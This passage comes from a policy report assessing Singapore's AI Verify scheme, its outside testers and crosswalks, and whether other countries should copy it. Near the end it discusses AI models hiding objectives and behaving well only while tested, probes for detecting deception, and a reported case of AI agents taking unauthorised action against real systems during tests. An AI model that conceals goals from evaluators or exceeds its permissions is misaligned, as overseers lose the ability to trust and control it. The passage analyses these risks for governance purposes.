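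The scheme nevertheless moves Singapore some way from self-testing towards outside testing. If a company hires an accredited tester, an outsider does much of the work its own staff could do under AI Verify, and a government-owned body has checked that the tester is competent. Vigil, a Foundation member that builds tools for recording what AI systems do, argues that AI providers can't credibly audit themselves. It compares the problem to the conflict of interest that made independent financial audits mandatory.

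In Singapore, a company still decides whether to hire a tester, what the tester may examine and whether anyone else sees the findings. It also usually pays the tester, which gives the tester a reason to keep the client happy. Accreditation could counter this if testers feared losing it over lenient work, but the published criteria cover the testing firm and don't mention reviewing the reports it writes for clients.

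### Why companies take part

Some companies appear to want evidence they can show customers. Tictag, which supplies data for training AI, writes in its AI Verify Foundation membership statement that AI Verify's reputation will help the company as it expands overseas. TenthNode, which serves small businesses, argues that few of them can produce proof of safety alone and that a shared standard would help. These are promotional statements on the Foundation's site, so they are better evidence of what the companies hope to gain than of actual benefits.

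Standard Chartered had a more practical reason. Mohammed Rahim, a group chief data officer at the bank, told Andrews that the pilot let it compare its own way of assessing AI with that of other parties. The bank could benefit from this even if no customer read the results. It had also worked with IMDA before and expected the project to be well run.

Regulators' expectations probably matter too, though indirectly. Several members mention them in their statements, and Derek Ho of Mastercard told Andrews that Singapore's use of American and international standards lets companies apply the same controls in several countries. But completing the sandbox does not assure a company that a regulator will approve of its system, so the company would have to value the preparation itself or expect stricter rules later.

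There is less public evidence that buyers make these tests a condition of a contract. According to the sandbox's terms, some testers had worked for free to gain experience and meet potential customers. In 2025 IMDA and the Foundation were working towards paying part of the testers' fees, so taking part does not show that a company would pay the full price. The Foundation blames the small market partly on a shortage of qualified testers, which accreditation may ease. If weak demand is the greater problem, more accredited firms will compete for the same few clients.

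### Whether testing has reduced harm

None of the published evidence shows that testing in Singapore has reduced harm to the public. Showing this would require tracing a fault from discovery to repair, then finding that the repaired system harmed fewer people. Verify AI's study documents faults, and Unique reports making changes, but neither published a second round of scores or tracked what happened to users.

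Testing may well have prevented some harm without anyone recording it. If the insurer corrected its chatbot, some drivers would have received better advice without knowing it. But companies that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than average, so a low rate of complaints about their products would not prove that the tests were responsible. Researchers would need incident records for similar tested and untested systems, or at least scores from the same system before and after repairs. The sandbox's testers could produce such scores by repeating their tests, if the companies agreed to release them.

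## Should other governments copy AI Verify?

A government could offer companies AI Verify's free software and checklists at little cost and still adopt other AI policies later. Relying on voluntary testing instead of a general AI law, as Singapore does, is a much bigger decision, and most of the disagreement is about that. Nobody has shown that AI Verify reduces harm, so its supporters mainly point to other advantages.

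### Guidance that can change

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. It notes that Singapore's approach can change faster than legislation and give companies practical guidance before anyone agrees on binding rules. The EU needed a new regulation to revise the timetable for parts of its AI Act, whereas IMDA can publish a new checklist itself.

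So far the difference in speed has been smaller than this suggests. AI Verify's checklist did not cover generative AI until May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. By then the EU's AI Act, which includes rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), had been in force for nearly ten months, although those rules did not apply until August 2025. The Foundation had, however, released Moonshot, its software for testing language models, in 2024.

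Hagemann adds in *From Soft Law to Soft Power* (2024) that soft law lets governments experiment, builds agreement they can base later rules on, and may head off "knee jerk" legislation. But it also gives companies less legal certainty in the long run, and agencies face criticism for bypassing the normal rulemaking process. Hagemann worked on AI policy at IBM, one of the Foundation's first premier members, but wrote in a personal capacity. The paper is mostly about the Model Framework, so it supports Singapore's soft law in general more than AI Verify.

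### One set of evidence for several countries

IMDA has tried to make AI Verify useful abroad by publishing "crosswalks", tables that match the checks in one framework to the requirements in another. It published the first in October 2023 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as part of an economic partnership between Singapore and the US, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*.

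Under NIST's framework, for example, organisations should have policies for measuring and managing AI risks. NIST (2023) matches this to checks under eight of AI Verify's eleven principles. A second mapping, NIST (2025), covers generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The standard's requirements on staff roles and on reporting concerns, for instance, correspond to several of AI Verify's accountability checks.

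The AI Verify Foundation argued that the first mapping would be a step towards reducing what companies spend on meeting multiple requirements. According to the foundation, Josephine Teo said in 2025 that mapping the frameworks would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. "Obligations" is a strong word, because both frameworks are voluntary. The mapping probably does save money for a company whose American customers ask about NIST's framework, but less for one whose customers don't.

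A mapping also doesn't commit anyone to accept the evidence. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists similar tables for other frameworks, including one from the software industry group BSA, so being listed doesn't mean that NIST considers a framework as rigorous as its own. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, warns in *Assurance as Infrastructure* (2026) that assurance is worth little if nobody else honours it. Lim also notes that work on mutual recognition with the United States is under way. Southeast Asian countries plan to sign a digital trade agreement in late 2026, which could help in the region if it covers AI testing.

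Test scores are harder to transfer between countries than documents. In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, government bodies that study and test AI, gave the same language model the same school maths problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy and the United States about 96.4%. The gap came from differences in how their software read the answers and how much space it gave the model to reason. After the institutes shared their code and went through the transcripts together, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. Companies that keep their tests confidential can't easily do this, and a table matching one checklist to another would not have revealed the problem.

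### Influence for a small country

Singapore has too small a market to have the EU's power over foreign companies, but it can offer other governments useful tools. Hagemann argues that Singapore and Japan are turning their domestic guidance into a region-wide system of regulatory expectations. Allen and colleagues see Singapore's influence in the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued in early 2024.

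This is better evidence of the influence of Singapore's guidance as a whole than of AI Verify's influence, because a regional guide to governance and ethics is more like the Model Framework than a set of software tools. AI Verify's own influence is clearer in the work with NIST, and Moonshot was one of two software platforms that the safety institutes used in their joint exercise. It is harder to find a government that has adopted AI Verify as its own national scheme.

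Influence is also a weak reason for other governments to copy AI Verify. Singapore gained attention partly by being early, and a government that adopts Singapore's tools now would probably add more to Singapore's standing than to its own.

### No duty to test

Prabhakar and colleagues point out that Singapore's voluntary approach creates no penalties and no general right of redress. Suppose a bank runs AI Verify, finds that its loan model wrongly rejects far more women than men, and does nothing. AI Verify gives a regulator no power to fine the bank and the rejected women no way to challenge the decision. For this reason, the scoring system that Prabhakar and colleagues propose rates how detailed a policy is separately from whether anyone has to follow it, so Singapore can score well on detail and less well on legal force.

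Lim replies that Singapore's binding rules are in existing laws on matters such as data protection, cybersecurity and online safety. Where these leave a gap, parliament can pass a narrow law quickly. When AI-generated deepfakes of candidates became a risk to elections in late 2024, parliament took about five weeks to ban them from election advertising. On this view, AI Verify only has to help companies show what they have done, because the law deals with the harm.

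The reply works best for harms that people can see. Lim acknowledges that Singapore moves fastest on the harms most visible to citizens, such as scams and deepfakes. A candidate can find a fake video and complain about it, but a woman refused a loan sees only the refusal and may never learn that the model treats women differently. Even if she did, she might struggle to win a case. Allen and colleagues note that people harmed by AI can sue under general law, for example for breach of contract, but that Singapore has no product liability laws. The deepfake ban also does not require anyone to test an AI system, so it can be used to punish some misuse but does not help to find faults in advance.

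Lim's advice to other countries starts with enforceable laws, then turns to assurance. A government that copied AI Verify without comparable laws, or the means to enforce them, would be copying only the voluntary part of Singapore's system.

The EU has gone further. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, run its own evaluations, impose fines, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

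There are options between these two approaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places that help shape the use of AI but have no leading developer. It found that guidance can have real force when it comes from a body that already has power over the recipient. For example, a bank that ignores its financial regulator's advice can expect the regulator to raise the issue at the next inspection. In Japan, companies that supply generative AI to the government must meet testing requirements, although these come from a guideline rather than a law.

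A government could likewise ask its own suppliers for an AI Verify report. It would then have to decide which results are good enough, a decision AI Verify leaves to the company.

### Industry's part in writing the tests

In 2025 Manoj Harjani asked in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines could deal with the more serious risks of AI. A reply published there that autumn, *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, questions the motives behind Singapore's approach. The reply is probably by Jason Grant Allen, lead author of *Governing intelligence*, which also criticises Singapore's model. Its author directs the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University, the post Allen held when he wrote *Governing intelligence*.

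The reply calls the light touch "a political and economic settlement" that helps capital and technology flow through Singapore instead of governing them more directly. The author argues that the AI industry grew out of decades of public investment, including American defence spending and East Asian industrial policy, so officials get the history wrong when they present light regulation as a way to protect innovation from the state, as they often do. If governments helped to build the industry, leaving much of its direction to companies is a political decision that benefits somebody. The author suggests that Singapore may need stricter rules for each sector as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale.

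The reply does not discuss AI Verify, but the criticism fits it fairly well. Companies that sell AI advised on the design and later gained a say in the Foundation's strategy, and IMDA has a duty to promote the industry as well as regulate it.

Making the software open source partly protects against company influence. If a company persuaded the Foundation to adopt a weak fairness test, a researcher could read the code, show what it misses and publish a better one. This protects the quality of existing tests but does less about missing ones, since the Foundation decides what goes into the official framework. It also doesn't affect the choices each company makes when running the software.

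Outside testers deal with some of those choices, because a specialist firm is more likely to notice that a client has picked easy data. But the client usually pays the firm and can keep the results private. AI Verify's software would work just as well under a different institution, so a country worried about industry influence could copy it and change who oversees it, for example by giving consumer groups and sector regulators seats on the governing body.

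### Whether it would work elsewhere

Allen and colleagues consider it an open question whether Singapore's approach would work in a country with a different size, institutions and regulatory culture. Singapore is small, its government prefers to seek consensus with industry, and one party has dominated its politics. They also stress that the government can intervene quickly with legislation, while legislation elsewhere may take much longer and meet more opposition.

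Singapore's ability to regulate quickly gives companies a reason to cooperate. A company that declines a voluntary test there knows that a binding rule could follow within weeks if something goes wrong. In a country where an AI law would take years to pass, the same company risks much less by waiting.

Experts interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that voluntary measures work differently across countries. In Japan, companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In Canada, the voluntary AI code carries little weight because major developers of the most advanced models have not signed it. These are individual experts' views, but they suggest that a government should look at how its companies treated earlier voluntary schemes before expecting much from a new one.

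Slow lawmaking can also be a reason to copy AI Verify. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and Chile's has been stuck since 2024. Companies in both countries are using AI in the meantime, and some testing is better than none. But a stopgap may take the pressure off lawmakers. Hagemann counts it as a benefit that soft law can forestall overly prescriptive rules, but it could also forestall a law that a country needs.

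Like Singapore, India has published AI testing methods without requiring anyone to use them, while South Korea has passed a general AI law that took effect in January 2026.

### Models built abroad

AI Verify is mainly for companies that use AI in a particular product, such as a bank with a loan model or a hospital with a chatbot. Schwab and colleagues argue that some of the worst risks come from the underlying model, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and behaviour that resists human control. A model acquires these abilities in training, and every application built on it has them, but testing one application may not reveal them. For example, the hospital could show that its chatbot gives the right doses without learning whether the same model can break into computer networks.

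Some of these risks appear before any customer has the model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that, during their capability tests, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people. A check by the company that later deploys the model would come too late to prevent this.

Other risks may not involve a local company. Lim gives the example of a cyberattack launched from abroad with the help of an AI model. Singapore would have no deployer to ask for a test report, and its security agencies or future laws would have to deal with the problem.

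Harjani criticises discussions of AI governance for paying too much attention to accidental harm, such as bias, and too little to deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems. AI Verify has improved on this. Schwab and colleagues found that it is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks. Across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, they also found only six provisions for assessing before release whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Five are in EU instruments, and the sixth, which is voluntary, is in AI Verify.

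Harjani also worries that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may create problems that existing forms of regulation cannot address. Singapore has stayed out of the debate about superintelligence and concentrated on what it can do about current systems. Harjani thinks governments need to prepare for the possibility now, even though they disagree about how likely it is.

Testing a model's behaviour has limits even when testers have the right model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call AI Verify the "strongest positive analog" among the seven cases they examine in detail, because many of its claims are narrow enough to check. For example, testers can measure whether a model's error rate differs between two groups. But behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because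 a model that conceals one during the test gives the same answers as a model that never had one.

Suppose 5 out of 100 models have a hidden objective. If a test catches three of them and passes the other 95 models, 97 models pass and two of those, about 2%, are still dangerous. If all five detect the test and behave well during it, all 100 pass and 5% of them are dangerous. Adding questions of the same kind would not catch these models, although it does help find failures that are merely rare.

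Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One source is linear probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. They cite one experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, and that parts of their proposal aren't yet feasible for the largest models.

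Few governments do much better than Singapore here. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, only six of them in binding law. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues also discuss the policy researcher Anton Leicht's view that countries without a leading developer can achieve more by governing how people use AI than by trying to constrain foreign laboratories. If Leicht is right, AI Verify's focus on applications is a sensible use of limited power, though somebody else still has to deal with the risks in the models.

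Singapore has begun to test models separately. Its 2023 national strategy commits the government to testing the most advanced ones, and its AI Safety Institute has the technical staff to take part in international exercises. These started modestly in 2024, when the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on maths, reading comprehension and performance in different languages, because they wanted to compare methods, not look for dangerous abilities. Singapore's institute has no enforcement powers, so it could not keep a model off the market if it found something alarming.

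Access to closed models is a harder problem. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and it gave only selected firms access to the model. On 12 June IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft to develop ways of testing models, including how safely they work in different languages, and to explore access to the most advanced ones. Microsoft has similar agreements with the British and American institutes, according to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026).

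Microsoft is not a leading developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google are. IMDA pointed out that it has its own model and offers many others through its cloud service, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could make testing easier, but models sold there have usually been released already. Testing through a cloud service would probably also show IMDA only a model's answers, not the internal evidence that Seth and Sankarapu consider necessary.
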